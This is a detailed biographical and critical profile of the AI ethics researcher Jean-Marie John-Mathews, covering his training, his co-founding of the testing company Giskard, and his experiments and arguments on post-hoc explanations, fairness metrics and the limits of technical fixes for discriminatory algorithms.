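# Jean-Marie John-Mathews: from research on AI ethics to co-founding Giskard

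## Who is Jean-Marie John-Mathews, and how did he come to AI ethics?

Jean-Marie John-Mathews is a French data scientist and researcher in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). He co-founded Giskard, a Paris company that tests AI systems, and is its co-chief executive. Before that, he earned degrees in data science, economics and philosophy, worked in industry, and wrote a doctoral thesis at Université Paris-Saclay on technical attempts to make AI ethical.

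The thesis is largely a critique of the tools engineers had built for ethical AI, such as statistics that measure discrimination and programs that explain a decision after the fact. John-Mathews had worked with AI models for several years before he wrote it. He finished it in 2021 and co-founded a company that sells tools for testing AI the same year. He may have dropped the criticism once he had a product to sell, or he may have thought that a good enough test could answer it.

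### From data science to philosophy

The dates of his degrees and early posts come mainly from a detailed but old profile by aivancity, a school of technology and business in Cachan, just outside Paris, where he has taught. The profile still lists him as a doctoral candidate. A newer speaker biography from Chatbot Summit, an industry conference, lists his doctorate as completed.

He first trained in statistics and economics. In 2014 he earned two master's degrees, one in data science and engineering from ENSAE ParisTech, a selective French college, and one in econometrics (the statistical analysis of economic data) from Sciences Po and the École Polytechnique. In 2015 he earned another in economics from the Paris School of Economics.

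By then he had already joined Capgemini Consulting, the advisory arm of a French IT group, as a data scientist. He started there in 2014 and met Alex Combessie, with whom he later founded Giskard. Combessie (2021), in *How did the idea of Giskard emerge?*, recalls late evenings at the office in 2015 when John-Mathews would explain random forests and how to collect data from websites automatically, while Combessie, then a strategy consultant, ranted about Excel and finance. Later that year John-Mathews moved to Thales, the defence and aerospace group, where he worked as a data scientist until 2018. Combessie writes that both men had seen AI projects fail because of misunderstandings with the business side.

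John-Mathews received a bachelor's degree in philosophy from the Institut Catholique de Paris in 2017, while he was still at Thales, and a master's from Paris-Sorbonne in 2018. The Org, a site that compiles career profiles, lists the master's at Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, a different university with an easily confused name. Aivancity, which gives Paris-Sorbonne, is the better source because it is a school that has had him on its staff.

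Combessie writes that his friend found a passion for philosophy and quit Thales for a PhD in AI ethics. An affectionate post by a business partner on the company's own blog is thin evidence of his friend's motives. But the dates support the order of events, since John-Mathews got his philosophy degree before he resigned and began the doctorate in the year he left.

### Models, black boxes and "responsible AI"

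The random forests of those evenings at Capgemini are a useful example of the kind of system he studies. A random forest is a machine-learning model, a program that learns from past cases how to score or decide new ones. Suppose a bank has records of ten thousand old loans, showing each borrower's income, debts and employment, and whether they repaid. A program can use these records to build a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions (is the income above 30,000 euros? has this person missed a payment before?) that ends in a decision. Anyone can read a small tree and see why it led to a refusal.

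A random forest consists of hundreds of such trees. The program builds each one from a different random sample of the records, then uses the prediction that most of the trees make. The forest usually predicts better than a single tree, but having so many trees makes it a black-box model, a machine-learning model whose workings are too complex for a person to follow directly.

An applicant whom the bank turns down will still want a reason. The usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the black-box model has made its decision. One common method makes many small changes to the applicant's details, runs each altered version through the model, and records which changes move the score most. The applicant might then learn that her short time in her current job counted against her most. This explanation only approximates how the model behaves near her case, and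 somebody has chosen how much of it to show her. The bank could avoid the problem by using only models that people can read, such as the small tree, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) treats the choice between transparent models and post-hoc explanations as a live debate, and reports a consumer-panel experiment whose results count against the explanations.

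Discrimination calls for a different instrument. A fairness metric is a number that compares how a model treats two groups, such as women and men. The simplest is the difference between their approval rates. Take 100 men and 100 women from the bank's old records, and suppose the model would approve 50 of the men and 30 of the women:

P(approval | man) − P(approval | woman) = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20

By this metric, the model treats women worse by 20 percentage points. Another popular metric counts only the people who repaid. Suppose 60 of the men and 36 of the women repaid, including everyone the model would approve. The approval rate is then 50/60 for men who repaid and 30/36 for women who repaid, which are both about 83 per cent, so the gap is zero. The model and the borrowers are the same in both calculations, and the bank can't determine by arithmetic which metric it should care about. Both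 metrics also require the bank to have already sorted people into men and women, and this dependence on official categories became central to John-Mathews's criticism.

In John-Mathews's thesis, "responsible AI" means a set of tools and methods that have emerged to subject AI to norms, according to the summary in the Institut Louis Bachelier's notice, *Thesis defense of Jean-Marie John-Mathews*. These are fairness metrics, explanation generators and "bias mitigation algorithms", which adjust the data or the model until a chosen fairness metric improves. A data scientist can run all of them on a computer. This meaning is narrower than the phrase's general use, which can cover almost anything a company does about the ethics of its technology.

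He studied these tools before he criticised them. TIB, the German national library of science and technology, lists two conference papers of his from 2019, early in his doctorate. One is about formalising fairness with metrics, and the other reviews the literature on interpretability, the study of how people can understand what a model does.

### The Good in Tech chair and the EU rights agency

During his doctorate, John-Mathews also coordinated the Good in Tech chair, a research programme on responsible digital technology partly funded by companies. It was backed by Institut Mines-Télécom (IMT), a group of French engineering and management schools, and Sciences Po, the Paris university of social sciences. According to his aivancity profile, he held the post from 2018. However, the Institut Louis Bachelier's *Good In Tech* page lists the chair's official dates as 27 May 2019 to 31 March 2025,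 and IMT gives its launch date as 12 September 2019. He may have helped to prepare the chair before it formally existed, or aivancity may have used the year in which his doctorate began.

Christine Balagué, a professor at Institut Mines-Télécom Business School, directed the chair at its launch with Marie-Laure Salles-Djelic, then dean of the School of Management and Innovation at Sciences Po. The Institut Louis Bachelier's page lists Balagué and the sociologist Dominique Cardon, of Sciences Po, as the scientific team. Both later wrote with John-Mathews. *From reality to world. A critical perspective on AI fairness* (John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué, 2022) sets out the sociological side of his case against technical fixes.

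The programme had four themes: how to measure responsible innovation, how to make technology responsible "by design", what a digital society might look like, and who should govern it all. John-Mathews's subject is closest to the design theme, under which the chair proposed to study opaque or discriminatory algorithms. In an interview for I'MTech's *Good in Tech*, Balagué complained that existing research initiatives had plenty of hard science but little human science, and presented the chair as a correction. John-Mathews was an obvious fit because he was a data scientist with a recent master's in philosophy.

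The chair was also friendly to business. Its backers included the insurer AG2R La Mondiale, the standards body AFNOR, the IT company CGI and the food group Danone. Balagué told I'MTech that partner companies supplied data and practical cases. She argued that customers accept technology more readily when it is responsible, and that responsibility must not slow innovation. John-Mathews may not have shared all of her views, but he spent his doctoral years among people who assumed that ethics and commercial products could go together, which makes his later move to a company less abrupt than it first looks.

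During this period he also worked at the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises on rights questions. His aivancity profile lists him as an analyst there in 2019–2020, while The Org lists him as a technical consultant from November 2019 to May 2020. Neither profile specifies his work there. The most likely candidate is the agency's study of AI, *Getting the Future Right*, published in December 2020, after he had left. FRA's researchers interviewed 91 officials and company employees, plus 10 experts, about the use of AI in social benefits, predictive policing, health services and targeted advertising. They found that organisations which assess an AI system in advance look mostly at its technical aspects and rarely at its effects on people's rights. John-Mathews expresses a similar concern about technical approaches in his thesis, but neither profile connects him with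 the study.

### The doctorate

John-Mathews began his doctorate at Paris-Saclay in 2018. He worked at LITEM (Laboratoire en Innovation, Technologies, Économie et Management), a laboratory with researchers from the Université d'Évry, a part of Paris-Saclay, and Institut Mines-Télécom Business School. Aivancity describes the degree as one in ethics, but he did the work among management researchers, and his methods reflect this. He ran consumer experiments and drew on sociology as well as the technical literature.

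His thesis, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Practice. Issues and Limits* (2021), proposes a technical device for bringing models under norms, makes four criticisms of such devices, and then revises the proposal in response. He defended it in Paris, at the Institut Mines-Télécom in villa Thoréton. The defence notice gives no date, supervisors or jury, and the thesis's catalogue entry gives only the year. Balagué is a likely supervisor, since she ran the chair, belonged to the same laboratory and wrote with him afterwards, but neither document confirms this.

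He kept publishing after co-founding Giskard. Besides the 2022 article with Cardon and Balagué, TIB lists two from 2023, one on how machine learning changes the selection of individuals and another, in French, on self-regulation as a framework for AI ethics.

### Teaching

For much of his career, he has taught subjects from both sides of his training. According to aivancity, he taught a course called "Algorithms & Public Policies" at Sciences Po, and mathematics and probability at PSL University. His Chatbot Summit biography lists quantitative methods, AI and public policy, taught at institutions including Sciences Po and Université Paris-Dauphine. Dauphine is part of PSL, so the two accounts may partly describe the same classes. His listed fields at aivancity are human-centred AI, emerging technologies and sustainable development, with no course title given. According to The Org, he started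 both lecturing there and working at Giskard in September 2021.

His link with the laboratory also continued after the thesis. LITEM's *Les webinaires mensuels de la Chaire Good in Tech* includes the programme for a webinar on ChatGPT, which lists him as co-founder of Giskard and associate researcher of LITEM. Balagué chaired the session, and John-Mathews spoke on how to evaluate large language models, the text-writing models behind chatbots.

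## What did his experiments show about explanations of AI decisions?

The debate John-Mathews joined was mostly theoretical. In 2019 the American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and instead build models that people can read, which she argued often perform just as well. Meanwhile, IBM and other companies were releasing tools that generate post-hoc explanations. John-Mathews compared the two approaches by asking a panel of French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan.

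### One refusal, four explanations

Every participant played the same applicant, who wanted to borrow 1,500 euros over 26 months. The instalments would take 4 per cent of the applicant's disposable income. The applicant had been in work for five years, owned a car, and had borrowed from the same bank once before.

John-Mathews took this profile from the German credit data, a public dataset of 1,000 loan customers with 20 features each, labeled as good or bad risks. He trained two models on this data. One was a logistic regression, which here adds up points for each feature. The other was a small neural network, a black-box model with two layers of ten artificial neurons. Both refused the applicant, and John-Mathews found them about equally accurate overall, as Rudin would have expected.

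One group of participants got no explanation. Another group saw the transparent model itself, as a table of points with a total for their own case:

43 (amount) + 9 (duration) + 36 (instalments) + 42 (employment) + 38 (car) + 33 (past loans) = 201

The bank lends only to applicants who score above 210 points. An applicant with the table can work out what would help. A loan of 6 to 12 months would earn 19 points for duration instead of the current 9, which would raise the total to 211 and get the loan approved.

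A third group saw a bar chart of Shapley values for the neural network's decision. A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is one feature's share of the gap between the model's score for this applicant and its average score. For example, if the average score is 70, knowing only this applicant's loan duration might move it to 50, knowing only the employment record might move it to 76, and knowing both might move it to 60. Duration then lowers the score by 20 points if it comes first and by 16 if it comes second (from 76 to 60), so its Shapley value is the average, −18. Employment raises the score by 6 points if it comes first and by 10 if it comes second, so its value is +8. The two values add up to −10, the difference between the applicant's score and the average. With six features, the calculation averages over 720 orders. The chart showed helpful features in green and harmful ones in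 red, with longer bars for larger effects. It didn't show what a different loan amount or duration would have done.

The last group read two counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision. John-Mathews chose changes an applicant could make. The bank would have accepted a loan of between 3,000 and 4,000 euros, or one lasting less than 12 months. It is odd that someone refused 1,500 euros could have borrowed at least twice as much, but this follows from the patterns the model had learned.

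### Feeling able and being able

John-Mathews presented the first results at the International Conference on Information Systems in Austin, Texas, in December 2021. The experiment had 400 participants, 100 per explanation. They rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the algorithm, knew how to change their application, and could predict the outcome of a different application. They then answered two factual questions on each ability, which gave a score out of 2 for each.

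| | No explanation | Points table | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, felt (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Understanding, tested (0–2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Ability to act, felt | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Ability to act, tested | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Ability to generalise, felt | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Ability to generalise, tested | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

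The most persuasive result concerns Shapley values, which were shown as bars. People who saw the bars felt better able to fix their application than people with no explanation, but they were hardly any better at it. John-Mathews interprets this to mean that the bars made people think they had the information they needed, when they knew nothing about the alternatives.

Counterfactuals appear to have made people worse at predicting other cases. John-Mathews suggests that they draw attention to the two features the applicant can change and away from everything else, and warns that companies could use counterfactuals to manipulate people. The drop in prediction accuracy is a less certain result because its p-value is 0.02, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty, and he reports checking whether outliers influenced the results only for those that met the stricter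 1 per cent level.

Readers of the points table also had an advantage in the tests. One question asked what would happen if the applicant owned life insurance instead of a car. The chances would fall, because life insurance earns 37 points and a car 38, but only people with the table could have looked that up. Shapley values did best on tested understanding, where the questions asked whether two features had worked for or against the applicant. The colours of the bars show this directly. So the scores partly reflect which explanation contained the answer. But readers of the counterfactual text averaged only 1.05 out of 2 on how to act, even though the text gave both answers. Perhaps many of them didn't believe that asking for more money would help.

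John-Mathews concluded that practitioners should prefer transparent models wherever they can, though he accepted that some tasks, such as recognising images, may not allow it. That seems right for a loan decision with six inputs, since the bank in the example would have lost no accuracy by using the model its customers could read.

### Denunciatory power

An applicant who can't work out how to get the loan might still notice that the refusal was unjust. John-Mathews studied this in *Some critical and ethical perspectives on the empirical turn of AI interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2022), published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. According to his 2021 preprint of the article, the polling company Kantar surveyed 800 people in eight groups of 100 over two weeks in June 2020. Each of the four explanations came once with an ordinary refusal and once with a sexist one.

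For the sexist refusal, John-Mathews looked in the German data for a woman whom the algorithm refused but would have accepted if she had been a man. Participants in those four groups, including men, saw "Gender: Female" among their details, and the model used gender in its decision. In the other four groups, neither the details nor the model included gender.

He uses the term "denunciatory power" for how well an explanation lets the person affected notice that a decision was unethical. He measured it by comparing reactions to the sexist refusal and the ordinary one when both came with the same type of explanation. Participants rated how fair the decision was, how much they trusted it and whether they wanted to contest it. He also counted how many left a critical comment in a free-text box.

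Shapley values, which had misled people about how to act, did best here. With them, average ratings for fairness and trust both fell from 3.7 to 3.3 when the refusal was sexist. With counterfactuals, none of the four measures changed significantly. John-Mathews writes that only Shapley values had significant denunciatory power, but his own figures show that the points table had some too. Among people shown the table, 51 per cent made critical comments after the sexist refusal, compared with 35 per cent after the ordinary one (p = 0.02).

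He then used these results to argue that companies can end up choosing explanations that do little to expose discrimination, even if nobody intends to hide it. Researchers had found it hard to define a good explanation in general, because what satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to an applicant. They increasingly tried several explanations on users and kept whichever scored best on qualities such as trust or satisfaction, an approach John-Mathews calls the "empirical turn". A bank that works this way will favour explanations that provoke less criticism, since criticism makes the algorithm less valuable to it. After the sexist refusal, 38 per cent of people given counterfactuals left a critical comment, compared with 55 per cent of those given no explanation, 55 per cent of those given Shapley values and 51 per cent of those given the points table. The bank would therefore pick counterfactuals,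 the explanation that did least to expose the sexism.

The denunciatory power of an explanation also depended on who received it, so companies might not be able to simply add it to the list of things they test. John-Mathews set aside the counterfactuals and compared reactions to the ordinary and sexist refusals under the other two explanations. The share of women who wanted to contest the refusal rose from 33 per cent after the ordinary one to 61 per cent after the sexist one, while the share of men rose from 49 to 60 per cent. The gap by education was wider. The share rose from 47 to 78 per cent among people with higher education and from 32 to 36 per cent among the rest. Less educated participants more often rejected algorithmic decisions in general terms, while graduates tended to criticise the calculation itself. He worried that explanations would leave the people with the least education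 least able to spot an injustice.

He saw two ways forward. Regulators could define interpretability independently of users' reactions, and experts or auditors could then check algorithms against that definition. Or companies could keep testing with users but make denunciatory power one of the goals, by simulating unethical decisions and checking whether many different kinds of people notice. By his own argument, though, a company has little reason to look for explanations that attract complaints unless someone makes it do so. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) had also already given a reason for outside regulation, objecting that a right to an explanation leaves individuals to challenge bad decisions and that few would use it.

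### How strong is the evidence?

The argument about incentives is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Counterfactuals differ significantly from no explanation on only one of the four measures, critical comments, with a p-value of 0.016. He compared three types of explanation with no explanation on each measure, and a standard correction for those twelve comparisons would require a p-value of about 0.004 or lower.

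In the preprint, the figure for contesting the decision falls from 58 per cent with no explanation to 37 per cent with counterfactuals, with a reported p-value of 0.1. For two groups of 100 people, those percentages should give a p-value of about 0.003. Perhaps he tested the average ratings rather than the percentages. If the percentages are the better measure, the evidence for his claim is stronger than he reported.

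A more basic problem is that the counterfactual text was identical in the sexist and ordinary conditions. It mentioned only the amount and duration of the loan, so it could not have revealed sexism to anyone. John-Mathews had picked this applicant because the algorithm would have accepted her as a man, so the text could truthfully have said, "You would have got the loan if you were a man." That would have been stronger evidence of sexism than any bar chart. The experiment instead tested a policy of mentioning only things that applicants can change.

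Banks might well adopt that policy, and the danger then comes from their freedom to choose what to disclose. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that firms may use that freedom for interests other than the applicant's. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a harsher case, in which a provider gives a favoured group advice that is easy to follow and a disfavoured group advice that is almost useless.

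The points table in the sexist condition also contains an error, at least as the preprint's appendix prints it. The total is again 201, copied from the version without gender. But the table's own entries for this woman add up differently:

44 + 9 + 35 + 41 + 37 (female) + 44 + 33 = 243

That is well above the threshold of 210, so the bank should have lent to her. A man would have scored 245, and the two-point difference would not have changed the decision. Participants who did the sum had a good reason, unrelated to sexism, to complain.

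A complaint also doesn't show that someone noticed the sexism, because John-Mathews counted every critical comment, including ones about income or years in work, and doesn't report how many mentioned sex. He infers that women and men reacted differently because the effect was significant only among women, but critical comments rose by 15 points among women and 10 among men. With roughly 100 people in each cell, chance could easily produce that five-point difference. The men also had to imagine being the woman who was discriminated against. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) found no significant difference between men and other participants in how they judged a discriminatory hiring algorithm.

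The two papers also seem to share half their data, so they are better read as two analyses of one survey than as independent confirmation. The conference paper describes 400 people who received an ordinary refusal and a plan to give 400 more a sexist one. The applicant, the group sizes and the ordinary points table match those in the larger study.

### The debate since

Philosophers have defended post-hoc explanation. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, points out that human experts also often make good decisions and reconstruct their reasons afterwards. Oh argues that approximate explanations can still yield knowledge if researchers state their limits and test them against evidence. This defence covers scientific models that researchers can inspect and explicitly excludes proprietary systems, which would include most banks' models. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning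 decisions*, argues more broadly that intelligibility should come before completeness in explanations of neural networks. An applicant may well prefer a short, usable answer to a complete one, but that doesn't remove John-Mathews's worry about who decides what to leave out.

Later experiments give his worry some support. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted every Black man would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. Some participants saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. Others also saw accurate but irrelevant material, such as the model's overall accuracy and profiles of similar candidates. Those who saw the most material agreed with the model 83 per cent of the time, against about 70 per cent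 for the others, and trusted it more than those who saw the least. The people with the least information noticed problems with race or gender most often (12 of 28). This is close to what John-Mathews feared, although the researchers designed the explanations to mislead and didn't arrive at them through user testing.

Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025), in *Making Power Explicable in AI*, come closer to his selection argument. They criticise the common practice of rating explanations by how plausible they look to people. In their work with neurosurgeons, a doctor was satisfied with the explanation of a prediction that turned out to be wrong. They argue that selecting for plausibility produces more explanations like this one, even though explanations are meant to expose a model's faults.

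Evidence for the gap between feeling and ability is more mixed. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI model's help. Neither feature importance scores nor counterfactuals that named a single alternative did significantly better than no explanation. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values improved people's estimates, but none of the explanations made people better at predicting the model's output. John-Mathews's counterfactuals already used ranges, so ranges alone are unlikely to fix the problem he found. By contrast, Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, found that counterfactuals helped people judge loan applications more accurately, even though participants found them harder to understand. However, the 288 participants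 acted as lenders, who need to know whether to trust the model, rather than applicants, who need to know whether to challenge it.

In a parole experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness helped people correctly deny parole to prisoners who went on to reoffend, with a negligible effect on overall accuracy. The gain was modest, but it suggests that an explanation's subject matters at least as much as the technique used to produce it.

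*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes cards that state the range within which a counterfactual's advice holds and which other changes could undo it. Such a card would have helped John-Mathews's applicant. People who read a counterfactual tend to assume that going further in the same direction is also safe, but in John-Mathews's points table a loan of 3,000 to 4,000 euros earns 52 points, while one of 4,000 to 5,000 earns only 37, fewer than the original request. The proposal makes the provider responsible for explaining these limits. Günther and colleagues think it could help companies meet the EU AI Act, whose Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. A card for the sexist refusal could not truthfully list sex among the features that make no difference. But the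 bank would still write the card, so an applicant would depend on someone outside the bank to check it.

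## What is his criticism of technical fixes for unfair algorithms?

In his thesis, *Ethics of artificial intelligence in practice*, John-Mathews drew on the engineering literature to build a scheme that would hold a model to norms on discrimination, opacity and privacy. He then made four criticisms of such tools. Two concern explanations, the subject of his loan experiments. The third is that methods for fighting discrimination put experts in control and leave critics with nothing concrete to challenge. The fourth is that AI weakens the institutions that used to give social criticism stable terms. By the end of the thesis, he had replaced this scheme with an "open and material enquiry", in which the people around a model keep asking what it is for and whether it is a good way to achieve that purpose.

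He developed the criticism about discrimination with two senior colleagues from the Good in Tech chair. Christine Balagué led the chair, and the sociologist Dominique Cardon directs the médialab, a research laboratory at Sciences Po. The three published the criticism in the *Journal of Business Ethics* as *From reality to world* (John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué, 2022).

### Reality and world

The three borrow their main ideas from Luc Boltanski, a leading figure in the "pragmatic" school of French sociology, particularly his book *On Critique*. Boltanski uses "reality" for the social order that institutions maintain by sorting people into agreed categories. In recruitment, these include sex, qualifications and past jobs. "World" is everything that happens, including what the categories leave out, such as a candidate's knack for calming angry customers. A "reality test" is an official assessment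 of people's qualities, such as an exam, a sports contest or a job interview. John-Mathews and his colleagues treat a hiring algorithm as a reality test because it ranks candidates using what a firm has recorded about them.

A woman the algorithm rejects can complain in two ways. She can point out that the firm hires fewer women than men with the same degrees. The three call this "realist" criticism because it relies on categories that institutions already keep. Or she can object that degrees and job titles miss what makes her good at the work, which is "radical" criticism because it challenges the categories themselves.

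In *The displacement of reality tests*, Cardon and John-Mathews (2023) give a real example from Cardon's university, Sciences Po, which has a special admissions route for pupils from schools in deprived areas. The route used the school's location to avoid selecting by parents' circumstances, so middle-class pupils at those schools can take places meant for poorer ones.

### Correcting a model by categories

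Most engineers who work on fairness respond to the realist complaint. To improve their chosen fairness metric, they can change the training data, for example by giving more weight to past examples of women who did well. They can change the training, so that the program looks for a model that predicts well and keeps the gap between groups small. Or they can keep the model as it is and change its decisions, for example by setting a lower pass mark for women. IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit offers methods of all three kinds, and a data scientist can try several and keep whichever scores best on the chosen metric.

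John-Mathews and his colleagues object that such a fix can make women more equal to men but less equal to each other. In an invented example, a firm shortlists applicants who score at least 70, which admits 40 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women. To close the gap, the firm lowers the pass mark for women to 60. Half of the women come from well-off families and went to schools that teach what the model scores highly.

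| | Applicants | Shortlisted before | Shortlisted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Women from well-off families | 50 | 18 | 38 |
| Women from poorer families | 50 | 2 | 2 |

The shortlisting rate is now 40 per cent for both sexes, so the metric shows no discrimination. But all 20 new places went to women from well-off families, whose rate rose from 36 to 76 per cent, while the rate for poorer women stayed at 4 per cent.

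A defender of metrics could reply that the firm should have measured class as well as sex. That would have worked here if somebody had thought of class and recorded it. Checking every combination of traits gets harder as the traits multiply. Ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 combinations, so a firm with 1,000 applicants would have less than one person per combination on average. Still, a firm could check the few combinations it has most reason to worry about. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a perfect score, but a weak reason to stop using metrics.

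The other objections are about who does the correcting. A team trying to make hiring fairer to women may consist mostly of men and bring the same habits to the task. The firm also has a reason to avoid corrections that make its model less accurate. Dropping applicants' addresses may reduce racial discrimination, since addresses often correlate with race, but it also reduces accuracy if addresses correlate with skills. John-Mathews and his colleagues conclude that one can hardly expect companies to correct themselves without some binding mechanism.

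John-Mathews still saw a use for technical tools after he had published his case against them. His later article *A self-regulatory framework for ia ethics* (2023) presents an interface on which data scientists compare models by fairness, interpretability and privacy and pick the one that suits their ethical preferences. The interface is probably a version of the thesis's original scheme, which covered almost the same three issues. He tested it on data scientists and found that they would willingly give up some performance for a more ethical model. He also sets out conditions under which the approach can fail. Data scientists presumably find it easier to choose the fairer model in a trial than at work, where an employer wants the accurate one.

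### More data in place of categories

Engineers have also tried to answer the radical complaint that broad categories misdescribe people, by dropping the categories and recording much more about each person. John-Mathews and his colleagues illustrate the change with two sets of loan data. One is the German credit data from his experiments, in which most variables are categories that anyone can understand. Employment, for instance, has five possible values, from unemployed to highly qualified.

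The other comes from a 2019 study of Chinese borrowers by Lu, Zhang and Li. For each applicant, the lending platform collected:

- online purchases, with the time, product, price, quantity and recipient of each order
- phone records, including calls, use of apps and movements tracked by GPS
- social media activity, including posts, followers and likes on Weibo.

The learning program finds whatever patterns predict repayment. Nobody decided in advance how a late-night order or a trip across town relates to someone's ability to repay. Lu and colleagues reported that phone and movement data made lending fairer to applicants with lower incomes and less education. Other researchers try to build fairness into the patterns. One method trains a neural network to condense each person's data into a description that predicts the outcome well but the person's sex badly.

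The three think this makes experts harder to criticise. Boltanski distinguishes two ways of holding power through tests. In "simple domination", an institution defends its test and repairs the faults that critics find. In "complex domination", it keeps changing the test, so a complaint about the old version no longer applies. The three see complex domination in the constant addition of new data. Experts justify each change by claiming to capture more of the world, and only they can work with the result. An applicant who suspects discrimination can't name the category that counted against her, because the model may not contain it. Even simple fairness metrics are hard for outsiders to understand. The three cite a 2020 experiment by Saha and colleagues in which people who agreed with a definition of fairness tended not to understand it.

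Cardon and John-Mathews place the change in a longer history, in which institutions answer criticism by collecting more information. This seems to be a fuller version of the thesis's last criticism. An exam judges only how candidates perform on the day, and critics object that it ignores their unequal starts. An office that allocates childcare places using a form considers a few facts, such as whether the mother is single, and is criticized for ignoring particular cases. So the office adds criteria and turns them into points, until parents can no longer see why the total is fair. Application files with letters and interviews provide still more information, but juries struggle to compare them, and a model that weighs everything at once starts to look attractive. By the time institutions turn to such models, much of the information comes from private companies, without the kind of public guarantee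 that the French education ministry gives the baccalauréat. Cardon and John-Mathews drew on workshops about French public algorithms, including those that assign childcare places, university places and hearts for transplant. *The Crisis of Social Categories in the Age of AI* (John-Mathews and Cardon, 2022) makes much the same argument more briefly.

The claim about criticism seems overstated. To calculate the difference in approval rates, an auditor needs only the decisions and the group each person belongs to, however many variables the model used. Lu and colleagues needed some way of telling who was poorer before they could say that phone data helped poorer borrowers. The auditor does lose an easy way to find out why a gap exists. Cardon and John-Mathews are more cautious than the 2022 paper on this point. They accept that people can still criticise the new tests, and that the tests had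 not yet gone far in fields such as recruitment, medicine and policing.

The larger danger may be that companies delete the information an auditor needs. Balagué's *De l'éthique de l'IA à la future régulation de l'IA act* reports on 20 interviews with designers of recruitment algorithms at start-ups and large companies. Their remedies for discrimination included removing age, sex, nationality and neighbourhood from the algorithm's input data. A firm that deletes all data on applicants' sex can't compare its treatment of women and men, while the model may still infer sex, perhaps from a career break. The designers did not mention fairness-corrected machine learning, explainability or any rethinking of categories. So the methods that John-Mathews and his colleagues criticise may have been more common in research than in the hiring software companies used.

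### The critical space

The three don't want to give up categories, because without some shared description of what a model is doing, nobody can hold its designer responsible. Instead they propose a "critical space", a four-step procedure in which many people probe a model and debate the categories that emerge. Their example is an algorithm that uses a video of each candidate's job interview and a record of their purchases to predict who will have the best evaluation two years after being hired.

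1. **Break down the objective.** The participants ask what a "good" candidate is and who decides. Hard-working, pleasant and competent are different things, and each suggests something to investigate.
2. **Experiment.** They change the inputs and watch the output. For example, they alter a candidate's purchases and see whether the recommendation changes.
3. **Look for stable patterns.** They repeat this until a trend appears. Suppose the algorithm picks too many people who smile in the interview, and that those who smile and also buy on impulse turn out to be bad employees. The participants now have a new category, smiling impulse buyers.
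4. **Debate the category.** They ask whether a firm may hire or reject people on this basis, and who these people are. They might survey people in the training data to find out their age, sex or background, and bring in outside auditors or an ethics committee.

This is a good way to find problems that nobody had listed beforehand. A firm checking only sex and race would never have asked about smiling. The procedure also addresses a problem Balagué found in her interviews. Some designers held themselves responsible for discrimination, others held recruiters responsible, and some described the algorithm itself as ethical. Bringing them together would at least make them discuss these disagreements face to face.

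The example has gaps, though. Changing a candidate's purchases can show how the algorithm responds, but not how well such a person would do the job. To learn that, the participants need records of real employees, and a firm has those only for people it hired. It is also unclear who has suffered an injustice. Hiring too many smiling impulse buyers is a mistake about how well they will perform. It becomes a question of discrimination mainly when the survey in the last step links the category to something like sex or class, and then the participants are again using the categories that institutions keep.

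John-Mathews and his colleagues want as many people as possible to take part, and they list end users, data scientists, ethicists and product managers. The end users of hiring software are usually recruiters. The list doesn't name rejected candidates, who have the strongest reason to look for faults.

### Could it work?

The three call their approach mainly speculative. They also concede that, while ethical charters may be too vague, a pragmatic ethics might be too flexible. They set rules for the discussion but not for its outcome, so a company could hold an open debate about smiling impulse buyers and then keep the algorithm unchanged. Their own point about binding mechanisms applies here, since a critical space would have more force if a regulator could act on its findings.

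They say an important limitation is their assumption that researchers will produce tools for exploring the inside of neural networks. They had some reason for hope in 2022, and cited work by Chris Olah and colleagues on how image-recognition networks work internally. They called this research highly promising but still experimental, and so complex that it was hard to state the principles behind a model's calculations. Tools that only specialists can understand would also do little to reduce the power of experts.

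The proposal may depend less on interpretability tools than the three supposed. Participants can change inputs and watch outputs on any model they can run, even if nobody understands how it works inside. Knowing what to change is harder, because 10,000 inputs form almost 50 million pairs, and "smiles and buys on impulse" is only one of them. People will mostly test the combinations they already suspect. The tools could suggest others, and would only need to be good enough to produce leads that the participants can then check by experiment.

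Time and money may be a bigger obstacle. For *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), Fahimi, Russo and colleagues interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe who work on fair AI. The interviewees did some work with social scientists and outside groups, but grant proposals, staffing, the need to publish and the difficulty of getting data and models limited it. They were also unsure what socially oriented research was supposed to involve. Most of them belonged to a single EU project, so they may not be typical. But that project was meant to develop interdisciplinary methods, and a company's product team with a launch date and no such brief would probably find it even harder to organise a critical space.

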